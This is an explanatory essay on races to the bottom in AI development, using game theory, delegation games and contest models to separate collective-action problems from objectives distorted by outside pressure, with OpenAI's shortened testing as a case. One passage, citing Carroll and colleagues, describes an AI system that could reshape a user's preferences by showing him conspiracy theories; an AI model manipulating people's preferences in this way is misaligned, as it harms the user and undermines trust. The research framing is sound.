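# How competitive pressure changes what actors optimise in races to the bottom

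## Races to the bottom and two explanations for them

In a race to the bottom, competitors successively lower a standard, or give up something they value, to gain or keep an advantage over one another. The phrase is most familiar from tax policy, where one government cuts its rates to attract businesses and its neighbours cut theirs to keep them. The same can happen to wages, pollution controls and the safety of a new technology. The pattern needs explaining because often nobody involved wanted the lower standard.

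OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is an example. In 2018 it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) cites the promise as a step against harmful races. OpenAI gave testers six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and they found some worrying capabilities only after two months. By April 2025, testers of a newer model, o3, had less than a week. TechBriefly (2025) attributed the shorter schedule to OpenAI's wish to keep its lead as competitors such as DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, gained ground. One tester called the change "reckless". The account relies on unnamed testers, and OpenAI's motive is less certain than the shorter schedule.

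Two explanations fit a story like this. Perhaps the people who run OpenAI care about safety as much as they did in 2018, but testing thoroughly now puts them at a disadvantage because rivals skip it. That is a collective-action problem in which every company would prefer that all of them test properly, but each gains by cutting its own testing. Or perhaps someone with power over the company, or over a team inside it, has changed its goals, so that it now gives safety less weight than its own people would without that pressure. Either situation could lead to the same week of testing, but they call for different remedies, since a pact among rivals may do nothing about an investor's demands.

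### The game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It describes each actor by an objective, which is what the actor is trying to bring about. A utility function represents the objective by assigning a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the actor prefers. The objective need not be selfish, so a company's utility can include the safety of strangers as well as its profit and its founders' pride.

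Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose between testing a new model fully and cutting the tests short. The invented numbers below represent each company's utility, with A's first. Utility here covers everything the company cares about, including safety.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts testing | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives an actor the most, given what the others do. If B tests fully, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by cutting. So cutting is A's best response either way, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each actor, in which every choice is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing their choice alone. The only one here is for both companies to cut, which gives each 1 instead of the 3 it would get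 if both tested. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma and say that a company that tests "cooperates" and one that cuts "defects".

Both companies can care as much about safety at the end of this story as they did at the beginning. Both would still choose the top left cell if they could choose together.

The table leaves out the public. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than whoever makes the choice. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake part that could lengthen stopping distances. A failure could have injured pedestrians, who had not bought the car and so could not punish its maker by shopping elsewhere. A race adds an externality between the racers, because whatever raises one company's chance of coming first lowers the other's. Harm to the public and harm to the racers don't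 always occur together. A price war, for example, is a collective-action problem for the companies in it but benefits their customers.

### When values stay intact

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, describe the AI safety race in these terms. They assume that coming first is worth more than coming second, and that careful development takes time and money that could have gone into speed. If one company cuts its safety spending to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut too. Once they have all done so, they hold roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but all their systems are riskier. This can continue until winning is barely worth it. A winner might even release a system it thinks is worse than no system at all, because it expects a rival's to be worse still.

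They believe that many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society. This is a collective-action problem, and not simply bad behaviour, because the companies want the safer outcome but cannot reach it individually.

They also give a condition for when cooperating pays. Let *p* be the probability that the other company cooperates. Write *a* for the payoff when both cooperate, *b* for cooperating alone, *c* for defecting alone and *d* for the payoff when both defect. A company should cooperate if

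*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

With the numbers in the table, the left side is 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1. Cutting corners is better by exactly 1 however much the companies trust each other, so trust alone cannot help them. Suppose instead that customers desert a company that cuts corners when its rival does not, so that cutting corners alone is worth 2 instead of 4. The right side falls to *p* + 1, and testing is better whenever *p* is above one half, so trust now matters a great deal.

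Askell and colleagues use the condition to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely: more trust, larger gains from mutual cooperation, smaller losses from cooperating alone, smaller gains from defecting alone, and larger losses when everybody defects. All five concern payoffs or beliefs, so they can change without a change in anyone's values.

Drug companies seem to be a counterexample, since they also want to reach the market early but do not generally race to the bottom on safety. The paper attributes this to regulation, liability and market forces, which make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures and so raise the "bottom" to a level most people accept. It also concedes that companies which enter a market late often do better than pioneers. Without at least a moderate advantage to being first, much of the incentive to race goes away.

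For most of their analysis, Askell and colleagues assume as a worst case that companies want only profit, though they say they do not find this plausible. They then warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. This warning is in tension with the rest of the paper. If it is right, a company's objective is not a fixed input to the game, because the way others treat the company can change that objective.

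### When someone changes the objective

Most decisions in a large organisation involve an agent acting on behalf of a principal. A chief executive is an agent of the shareholders and a principal to the staff. Principals cannot watch everything their agents do, so they steer them with targets, bonuses, deadlines and the threat of dismissal.

An earlier episode at OpenAI looks more like this. In 2024 the company's safety team had one week to run a new set of tests for catastrophic risks on GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which relays reporting by the Washington Post, team members felt pressure to hurry to meet a May launch date set by the company's leadership. Invitations to the launch party had gone out before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. A member of the company's preparedness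 team was less critical, saying in a report carried by the Sun Journal that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed".

These accounts do not cite a rival's release as the reason for the date. Executives may well have had one in mind, but management set the safety team's deadline, and an agreement with safety teams at other companies would not have changed it.

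An actor's considered values are what it cares about when judged apart from outside pressure, and its operative objective is what its choices maximise. Objective distortion is a gap between the two caused by outside pressure. A pure collective-action problem involves no such gap. It is unclear whether there was one in the GPT-4o case. The staff who complained clearly still cared about thorough testing, but the deadline may have shifted the team's operative objective towards shipping on time. Or it may only have meant that staff risked their jobs by being thorough.

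Developers do not always give way to competitive pressure. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of a new model (*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Otago Daily Times, 2026). On 30 November its competitor Anthropic put off training its latest model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that any particular incident lay behind the delay and said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Anthropic had first sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, so it had many new shareholders as principals.

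Amodei also asked for rules that would block any developer from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to want such rules, but under the table's payoffs it has no reason to go first. So either the six-week delay hurt Anthropic less than the table's payoffs imply, or it brought the company something in return, such as reputation, or Anthropic's leaders valued safety enough that the game was never a prisoner's dilemma for them.

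### Where the ideas come from

Much of the current discussion goes back to *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014). It describes more than a dozen traps, including arms races, fish farms that pollute the lake they share, and families who take second jobs to outbid each other for houses. Alexander sees one principle in all of them. In a competition over some prize, competitors find that they can improve their chances by sacrificing something else they value. The ones who make the sacrifice do well, and the others eventually disappear. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but all of them are worse off in absolute terms, and the process repeats with the next value that anyone can trade away.

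Alexander does not think these races always reach the bottom. Spare resources slow them, and so do physical limits, since people can't keep working without sleep. Companies also have to satisfy customers to win, and politicians have to satisfy voters, so competition still serves some human values. People can also coordinate to limit these races through governments, professional codes or social disapproval.

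Later writers kept using the name Moloch. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traced the title of a 2025 paper about AI through Alexander to Ginsberg. Ruby and Ravid's *Moloch*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term as a bad Nash equilibrium. Its example is scientists who spend ever more time on grant applications to keep up with colleagues doing the same, and end up with less time and no more money.

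Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, restated the idea more soberly in 2020, calling it value erosion. Writers on AI races had concentrated on the trade-off between safety and performance. *AI Governance*, a later chapter in which Dafoe restates the argument, extends it to anything of value that trades off against success in a high-stakes contest. He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding values such as privacy and relative equality. He also cites Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress, in which the reply to proposals to break up Facebook was that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Dafoe argues that, in the long run, competition could favour organisations, countries or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values.

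The common objection is that centuries of competition have left people richer and freer. Dafoe replies that the gains since the industrial revolution may have depended on machines making human labour more productive, so that power and wealth required educated and cooperative citizens. AI could end that need if it replaces labour more than it assists it. This explanation is a conjecture, and Dafoe says the mechanisms need much more work.

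Neither Alexander nor Dafoe separates the two explanations. Alexander's sweatshop owner still wants to pay his workers more but cannot, because cheaper competitors would ruin him. A few lines later, companies in such an industry have abandoned every value except profit, which means their objective has changed. Alexander compares them to rats on a crowded island, where the lineages that make art starve and the others multiply, so the population can change without any individual rat changing what it values. Dafoe writes of pressures that push decision makers to sacrifice a value, but does not say whether they still hold it afterwards. His commercial examples of excessive risk are Boeing's handling of the 737 MAX airliner and Uber's efforts to catch up in self-driving cars. He groups both under pressure to generate profit, which can come from rivals, shareholders or both. The distinction matters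 little for a general warning about competition, but it matters when deciding whom to regulate or what to change.

### Four ways pressure can act

Competitive pressure here means how much a small extra investment in winning raises an actor's chance of winning when rivals' efforts stay fixed. This pressure and the demands that principals pass down because of it can lower a standard in at least four ways. Alexander's factory owner can serve as an example of all four.

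- Pressure can raise the price of a value: the owner cares about decent wages as much as ever, but each increase now loses him more orders.
- It can rewrite the objective: his investors tie his pay to quarterly profit, and he starts to run the factory by that number.
- It can select who survives: generous owners go bankrupt and harsh ones remain, without any owner changing his mind.
- It can change what people care about: after ten years in the trade, the owner sincerely believes that low wages are fair.

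A survey of wages in the industry would show the same decline in every case.

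## The formal difference between a distorted objective and a collective-action problem

In a collective-action problem, a company makes the right choice by its own considered values, given what its rivals do. Its managers may wish that the whole industry had tested properly, but they have no reason to wish that they alone had. If outside pressure has distorted the company's objective, they do have a reason, because testing properly would have been better by the company's considered values even while everyone else cut corners.

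The regret criterion uses regret in the game-theoretic sense, which is the difference between what an actor got and the most it could have got by acting differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. In a pure collective-action problem, each actor's regret is zero, even if the joint result is terrible.

### When defecting is the right choice

Competition between developers who value safety becomes a collective-action problem only under some conditions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes.

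Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, sets out two conditions. The first is that each actor does better by defecting, whatever the others do (dominance). The second is that everyone is better off when all cooperate than when all defect. Together these conditions guarantee exactly one equilibrium, which is worse for everybody than full cooperation. Among identical actors, an equilibrium of this kind also implies both conditions. Dasdan proved the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

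Askell and colleagues use a looser definition that requires only that an actor gain by defecting, given what it expects the others to do. This definition covers some arms races that dominance would exclude. In one example, which Dasdan takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, a state prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the others, and arms only because it doesn't expect it. The regret criterion also covers this case, because if the others do arm, arming was the state's best choice.

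Both definitions take payoffs as given, so how they classify a case depends on whose payoffs are used. Dasdan wrote partly in response to two decades of observing software companies, whose leaders demanded more output after each gain in productivity, even when the cost-cutting threatened the organisation's own future. The paper treats this as a coordination failure among firms. But a firm that endangers itself by cutting costs may be harming itself whatever its rivals do. In that case, defecting would be the dominant strategy when payoffs are measured by the executives' targets, but not when they are measured by the firm's considered values.

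### What rivals can share

The actors in a collective-action problem can't literally share one objective, such as a safe technology, because then none of them would gain by defecting. If actors have identical utility functions, the best outcome for one is the best outcome for all, and any actor who departed from it would lower their own utility along with everyone else's.

Such actors can still get stuck with an outcome they all like less. Two companies might both prefer a new safety standard but keep the old one because each expects the other to keep it, and a standard is useless to a company that adopts it alone. Talking to each other is enough to solve this problem, because once they agree to switch, neither has a reason to cheat.

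If the rivals in a prisoner's dilemma share an objective, it must be a good that benefits all of them, though each alone bears the burden of its own contribution. They agree that safety is valuable but disagree about who should bear the burden of providing it.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Two actors, A and B, each choose whether to take care (*a* = 1) or not (*a* = 0). Care by either one is worth *v* to both of them, and costs the one who takes it 4. Each actor's payoff is

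*v*(*a*₁ + *a*₂) − 4*a*,

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two choices and *a* is the actor's own. Two laboratories might be in this position if they share a reputation, so that an accident at one frightens away the customers of both. The table gives A's payoff for two values of *v*.

| | *v* = 3 | *v* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 2 | 6 |
| Only A takes care | −1 | 1 |
| Only B takes care | 3 | 5 |
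| Neither takes care | 0 | 0 |

When *v* is 3, A does better by skipping care whether B takes care (3 against 2) or not (0 against −1). The same is true for B, so both skip care and each gets 0, instead of the 2 each would get if both took care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither regrets its own choice. When *v* is 5, each does better by 1 if it takes care, whatever the other does, so both take care and each gets 6.

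Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) compares the externality of a person's choice with what he called its internality, the effect on the person who makes it. A prisoner's dilemma arises when the two have opposite signs and the externality is larger. With *v* = 3, taking care leaves the actor worse off by a net 1 and the other better off by 3. With *v* = 5, it leaves the actor better off by 1 and the other by 5, so there is no conflict.

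Now suppose that care is worth 5 to each actor by its considered values, but outside pressure makes both behave as if it were worth only 5(1 − λ). The pressure weight λ runs from 0, where there is no pressure, to 1, where the actor ignores the value of care. A bonus that depends mostly on delivery dates might have this effect on a manager.

An actor deciding alone still takes care as long as 5(1 − λ) > 4, or λ < 0.2. Two actors who can make a binding pact compare both taking care with neither taking care. Under the pact, each benefits from both actors' care, so the pact looks worthwhile as long as 10(1 − λ) > 4, or λ < 0.6.

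This gives three ranges of λ. Below 0.2, the objective is distorted but behaviour is unchanged. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the pressure creates a prisoner's dilemma. At λ = 0.5, each actor behaves as if joint care were worth 1, both skipping it 0, and taking care alone −1.5. Both skip care, but they would sign a binding pact to take it. Above 0.6, they would refuse the pact. At λ = 0.7, each actor sees joint care as a loss of 1, although by their considered values each forgoes 6 when both skip it.

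In the middle range, each actor would gain 1, by its considered values, from taking care alone without a pact, so the actors are not in an ordinary dilemma. Someone who watched them sign a pact and start taking care would probably conclude that they had been in one. When both skip care, each loses 6, of which 1 comes from its own choice and 5 from the other's, so most of the harm to a distorted actor here comes from its rival's distortion.

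The upper threshold also depends on the number of actors. Schelling paid close attention to the smallest coalition whose members gain by cooperating even if nobody else does. In this example, a coalition of *k* actors gains when *k* × 5(1 − λ) is more than 4. At λ = 0.7, two actors are too few but three are enough, because each would value the benefit at 4.5 and give up 4. Ten actors would favour a pact covering all of them at any λ below 0.92. Willingness to sign therefore becomes weaker evidence against distortion as the group grows.

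### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a more general way to distinguish the two kinds of failure when people delegate decisions to machines. In its main example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road on behalf of a passenger. A failure of control occurs if a car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the scenery, and a failure of cooperation occurs if both cars take the same road and cause congestion.

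A delegation game has two sets of payoffs for the same choices. The agent game contains the utilities of the machines, which make all the decisions, and the principal game contains the utilities of the people affected by those decisions.

The paper does not treat a single actor's earlier or considered values as the "principal" and its operative objective as the "agent". The mathematics still applies under that interpretation, because it requires only two sets of payoffs for the same choices.

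The paper defines four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, with 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.
- Individual capability is how well an agent serves its own objective, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match one another's.
- Collective capability is how much of the gap between self-interested play and the best joint outcome the agents manage to close, whether by contracts, communication or norms.

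High scores on control don't guarantee a good result. One of the paper's lemmas uses a prisoner's dilemma in which every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and pursues them perfectly, so no objective is distorted. The agents still face a collective-action problem, and the only equilibrium can destroy almost all of the welfare at stake.

Similar preferences don't guarantee a good result either, although identical ones rule out a race to the bottom. Another lemma uses the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a sum of money. Both receive the lower sum, with a small bonus for whoever named it and a small penalty for the other. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so in the only equilibrium both name the lowest sum allowed. As the number of possible sums grows, the players' preferences become almost identical, yet in equilibrium they still lose almost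 everything they could have had.

The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' loss, meaning the gap between their best attainable average welfare and what they get:

loss ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m̂ᵢ*(1 − IA*ᵢ*) + *r*[(*w*₀ − *w*_ε) + (1 − CC)(*w*⋆ − *w*₀)] + *R*.

Here *n* is the number of principals, IA*ᵢ* is the individual alignment of agent *i*, and *m̂ᵢ* is the strength of its principal's preferences. *K* is a constant that depends on the distance measure. The sum is the part of the limit that comes from misalignment. In the square brackets, *w*₀ − *w*_ε is the welfare that agents lose through their own mistakes, CC is their collective capability, and *w*⋆ − *w*₀ is the gap between their best joint outcome and their worst equilibrium. The factor *r* converts the agents' units into the principals'. *R* is a remainder that is zero when the conversion is the same for everyone,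 as in the care example.

Individual alignment compares A's considered payoffs with its operative payoffs. With *v* = 5, A's considered payoffs for the four outcomes, in the order of the table above, are 6, 1, 5 and 0. At λ = 0.5, its operative payoffs are 1, −1.5, 2.5 and 0. The zero point and scale of a utility function are arbitrary, so the method first removes them. Subtracting each list's average gives 3, −2, 2, −3 and 0.5, −2, 2, −0.5. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squares) then puts both on the same scale. The distance between the results is about 0.72, and alignment is 1 minus half of that, or about 0.64.

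| λ | Apparent value of care | Acting alone | With a binding pact | Individual alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Takes care | Takes care | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | Takes care | Takes care | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Skips care | Takes care | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | Skips care | Skips care | 0.42 |

Alignment falls steadily while behaviour changes in jumps, so a drop in alignment can go unnoticed until it crosses a threshold.

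The theorem separates the two cases. In the undistorted dilemma, with *v* = 3, the misalignment term is zero and the cooperation term is 2, exactly what each actor loses. With *v* = 5 and λ = 0.7, the cooperation term is zero because the actors have already reached the best joint outcome under their operative objectives, so better cooperation would not help them. The misalignment term is about 11.7, well above the true loss of 6, so the theorem gives an upper bound on the loss but does not measure how much each cause contributed.

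A test for dilemmas that used only operative objectives would miss this last case. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) identifies a social dilemma by its price of anarchy, which compares the best total welfare with the total that self-interested play produces. At λ = 0.7, the two are equal under the operative objectives.

Sourbut and colleagues also tried their measures on randomly generated games. The principals' welfare rose as any one of the four measures increased while the others were held at 0.9. In small games, alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was also easier to estimate from limited data, but they assumed an observer who could see the payoffs of both principals and agents. Nobody has a list of a company's considered values to compare with its conduct, and the distinction is easiest to challenge on this point.

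### Can any pressure count as a payoff?

Suppose an engineer skips a test because her manager would otherwise dismiss her. An economist might say that nothing has distorted her objective, because her payoff includes keeping her job, so skipping the test is her best choice. The same argument could be made about any pressure, in which case nobody would ever act against their own objective.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Knowing what the engineer would do in every possible situation is therefore not enough to deduce what she wants. She might be perfectly rational and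 want to do exactly what she does, or perfectly irrational and want the opposite.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these absurd explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one needs "normative assumptions", judgements about what counts as a sensible want or a mistake, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

The objection is therefore right that behaviour alone never proves distortion, but nor does behaviour alone prove the economist's version. "She is rationally protecting her job" also rests on normative assumptions, and adding a new payoff after every surprising choice doesn't explain any of those choices.

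A critic who commits to a particular payoff does make predictions. In the example with *v* = 5, a threat that lowers A's payoff from taking care by 1.5 is enough to make A skip it, and so is a pressure weight of 0.7. But A still values B's care at 5 under the threat, whereas under the pressure weight A acts as if it were worth only 1.5. The two kinds of actor would therefore give up very different amounts to make a rival more careful. An engineer who is merely afraid for her job should still want strict testing at other companies, where her job isn't at stake, while one who has come to work only towards the launch date should hardly care.

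Whether an objective is distorted also depends on whose objective it is. Losing her job would be a real harm to the engineer, so by her considered values she may have chosen correctly when she skipped the test. But that harm is not a drawback of testing for the company. The same skipped test can involve no distortion in the engineer's objective and a serious one in the company's, so a diagnosis has to be about a specific actor.

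### Choosing a benchmark

The economist Amartya Sen attacked the idea that a single ranking of outcomes could describe everything about a person. In a passage from *Rational Fools* (1977) reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says economists expect one ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what they should do, and describe their actual choices. He wrote that somebody with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

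Sen instead proposed letting people rank their own preference rankings. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains that John Harsanyi had already separated a person's ethical preferences from their subjective ones, but gave no way to choose between them when they conflict. A ranking of rankings provides a way to choose. A manager might act as if care were worth 1.5 and still prefer to be someone who acts as if it were worth 5. The manager's own preference then gives an observer a reason to use 5 as the benchmark.

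The analysis gets harder when pressure lasts long enough to change what people prefer. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently never wants to see them, but he would always want to if the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single course of action is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have.

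In the care example, the actor's considered values and operative objective both favour taking care when λ is 0.1, so nobody needs to decide which is authoritative. When λ is above 0.2 they conflict, and whether the actor has made a mistake depends on which one is used as the benchmark.

Always using the earlier preferences would require the system to keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he started out as one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of handling changing preferences and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe manipulation or welcome help, depending on the situation it represents, which means that no formula can determine which preferences to use as the benchmark.

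The cause of the change is a better guide to which values should be the benchmark. An executive who stops valuing a test after learning that it never catches a fault has changed her mind for a reason relevant to the test. A bonus for launching early gives her no information about whether the test works. If her concern for testing fell only because of the bonus, and she would still endorse her old view on reflection, the old view is a good candidate for the benchmark. This approach is still fallible, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Anyone who claims that an objective is distorted should therefore state which values they are using as the benchmark, and why.

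Armstrong and Mindermann define interference with a person's preferences in terms of regret. An outside party overrides a reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour scores badly by that function. They note the awkward consequence that merely failing to make someone more rational would count as overriding their reward function. Objective distortion is narrower because it requires outside pressure to have caused the regret.

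### Three tests for real cases

Once an observer has chosen a benchmark, the example suggests three tests.

The most direct test is whether the actor feels unilateral regret, meaning that by its considered values it would have done better to act differently even if its rivals had behaved exactly as before. A company that says "we would have tested longer if the others had" is describing a collective-action problem, while one that says "we should have tested longer anyway" is describing a distorted objective or an ordinary mistake. The test relies on candid answers, and people under pressure have reasons to blame their rivals.

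A second test is whether the actor would sign a binding pact that also covered its rivals. Schelling's paper begins with ice hockey players, who at the time mostly played without helmets. One told Newsweek in 1969 that going without was foolish, but that he did it because the others did, and that everyone would wear a helmet if the league required it. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always supported such a rule in secret ballots. A secret ballot lets players answer without worrying about what their opponents will think.

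But the players' reasons were mixed. Many believed a helmet would make them less effective, which fits a dilemma. Others feared ridicule or were vain. A player who goes bareheaded only because he fears ridicule, and who thinks it foolish even when everyone else does it, may regret his own choice as well as the general practice. Both kinds of player would wear helmets under a rule requiring them, so a player's support for the rule doesn't show which kind he is.

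Companies sometimes ask for rules too. Askell and colleagues report that Microsoft called for regulation that would make companies invest in safeguards against the misuse of facial recognition. This is some evidence that Microsoft valued the safeguards and wanted its competitors to bear the same cost. It is weaker evidence than signing a pact, because asking for a rule is easy and a large company may cope with regulation better than its smaller rivals. A refusal to sign is also ambiguous. The actor may doubt that anyone will enforce the pact, or may never have cared about the value it protects.

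The remaining test is to remove the source of the pressure and see what the actor does. If a company drops its launch bonuses and its engineers go back to thorough testing while rivals still cut corners, the bonuses were probably distorting the engineers' choices. If nothing changes, a collective-action problem becomes more likely. This test relies on behaviour instead of testimony, but it can fail when habits or values have changed permanently. It also requires removing only that pressure, because if the rivals disappear at the same time, their absence could explain the change equally well.

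The table applies the tests to five versions of the care example, assuming in each that the rival skips care.

| Considered value of care | λ | Regrets its own act? | Would sign a pact? | Once pressure ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | No | Yes | No pressure to remove |
| 5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Takes care |
| 5 | 0.7 | Yes | No | Takes care |
| 1.5 | 0 | No | No | No pressure to remove |
| 3 | 0.5 | No | No | Still skips care, but would sign |

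The actor with a considered value of 1.5 doesn't think care is worth its cost, even if everyone shares the burden. It behaves the same as an actor with a considered value of 3 and a pressure weight of 0.5, since both act as if care were worth 1.5.

The regret criterion is also difficult to apply to that last actor. By its considered values, the actor is in a prisoner's dilemma, so skipping care is not in itself a mistake. Its mistake is refusing the pact, which would have left it better off by 2. An observer using the criterion will find this mistake only if they count signing or refusing as one of the actor's choices. Pressure can therefore do harm by making actors reject an agreement that would have solved a problem they already had.

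## Unchanged values that become more expensive to keep

An actor can value something as much as before and still give up more of it, simply because keeping it now lowers the actor's chance of winning by more than it used to. Dafoe describes competitive pressure, which measures this effect, as the slope of a curve that plots an actor's chance of winning against its investment in winning. Where the slope is steep, moving a little time or money from safety to speed greatly improves that chance.

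In a lottery the slope is zero, because effort makes no difference. It is also close to zero for a company so far ahead or behind that more effort would change little. It is steepest when rivals are level and investment reliably improves performance. Dafoe expects a steeper slope to drive some actors out of the competition and lead the rest to put more into winning and less into everything else.

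### A contest with fixed values

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have one unit of resources to split between winning and something else they value, such as thorough testing. A puts *x* into winning and keeps 1 − *x* for testing, which is worth *s* to it per unit. B puts *y* into winning. The winner gets a prize worth *V*, and A's chance of winning it is

*x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*).

The exponent *r* measures how decisive the contest is. If A invests twice as much as B, A's odds of winning are about 1.4 to 1 when *r* is 0.5, 2 to 1 when *r* is 1, and 4 to 1 when *r* is 2.

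A's payoff is its chance of winning times *V*, plus *s*(1 − *x*). It does best by moving resources into winning until the last bit gains as much through the prize as it loses in testing. The gain is *V* times Dafoe's slope, which in this contest is

*r* · *x*^(*r*−1) · *y*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)².

The rivals are identical, so in a symmetric equilibrium *x* = *y*, and the slope simplifies to *r*/(4*x*). Setting *rV*/(4*x*) equal to *s* gives

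*x* = *rV*/(4*s*).

The table uses *V* = 20 and *s* = 10.

| Decisiveness *r* | Invested in winning | Left for testing | Chance of winning | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/2 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 10 |

Testing is worth 10 per unit in every row. Both rivals eventually abandon it only because the contest becomes more decisive, and neither becomes more likely to win. If they had agreed to invest almost nothing in the contest, each would have expected a payoff of nearly 20. In the last row, each expects 10, the same as it would get by leaving the contest and spending its whole unit on testing. This fits Dafoe's expectation that some actors will drop out.

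An observer who didn't know that *r* had changed would wrongly conclude that the pressure weight λ had risen from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. Solving the formula for *s* with *r* still at 0.5 gives an apparent value of 5 when each rival invests 0.5, and 2.5 when each invests everything.

A real distortion can produce the same behaviour. If *r* stays at 0.5 but a bonus scheme makes both rivals act as if testing were worth 5, each invests 0.5. Judged by its considered values, A could then gain about 0.8 by cutting its investment to 0.24 while B stayed at 0.5. In the undistorted contest with *r* = 1, A cannot gain by changing only its own investment. To tell the two cases apart, an observer needs to know how much investment improves the chance of winning.

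But Dafoe's slope is easy to mismeasure. In equilibrium it equals *s*/*V*, or 0.5, in all three rows, because rivals keep investing until it falls to that level. The increase in pressure is visible only when comparing slopes at the same level of investment. With both rivals investing 0.25, the slope is 0.5, 1 and 2 as *r* rises.

By contrast, rivals invest less when the contest is uneven. If *r* is 1 and each unit B invests counts as much as nine of A's, both invest 0.18 instead of 0.5. A has a one-in-ten chance of winning, and neither rival finds it worthwhile to give up much testing.

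### Whether the harm needs an externality

A commenter on Dafoe's 2020 post doubted that competition itself was to blame, since buyers of cars and baby products pay extra for safety and makers compete to provide it. The commenter agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but only because unsafe AI endangers third parties. If it endangered only developers and their customers, there would be no great problem. Another participant objected that carmakers had taken decades to fit seat belts as standard. The reply was that buyers hadn't wanted them, as 2 percent of Ford's customers paid for belts when the company offered them as a $27 option.

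Dafoe replied that he meant the developer's own safety, and perhaps the world's, rather than the safety of customers. In particular, he meant the part that doesn't help the developer win. If customers reward safety, competitors will supply it, and that part counts as performance. This answers the point about cars, but it makes the claim less informative because it defines the safety at risk as the safety that competition doesn't reward. How much of all safety fits that definition remains an empirical question.

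He also argued that rivals can waste resources even when the only risk is to themselves. His example was the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Someone may rationally accept more danger to themselves to keep up as a contest intensifies. The rivals still impose an externality on each other, which leads them to invest more in winning than is good for them.

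The contest above is an example. A's testing benefits only A, yet the rivals still lose up to half of what they could have had. The commenter is right that there must be an externality, but it doesn't have to endanger the public.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each externality contributes in a model of three AI labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain. Labs that arrive earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize, and a parameter κ sets how much a head start improves those odds. When κ is zero, a head start doesn't improve them at all, which is Dafoe's flat slope.

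Gan compares labs by their "hurdle", the reduction in cumulative hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, the hurdle is just the monthly discount rate *d*, which reflects impatience. For a racing lab it is

*Nd* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Discounting counts *N* times because a lab that bears only a third of the hazard it creates demands three times the reduction before it slows down. The other term is the contest. In Gan's main scenario the common rule's hurdle is 0.25 percent a month and the racing hurdle is 8.3 percent, of which the contest supplies 7.5.

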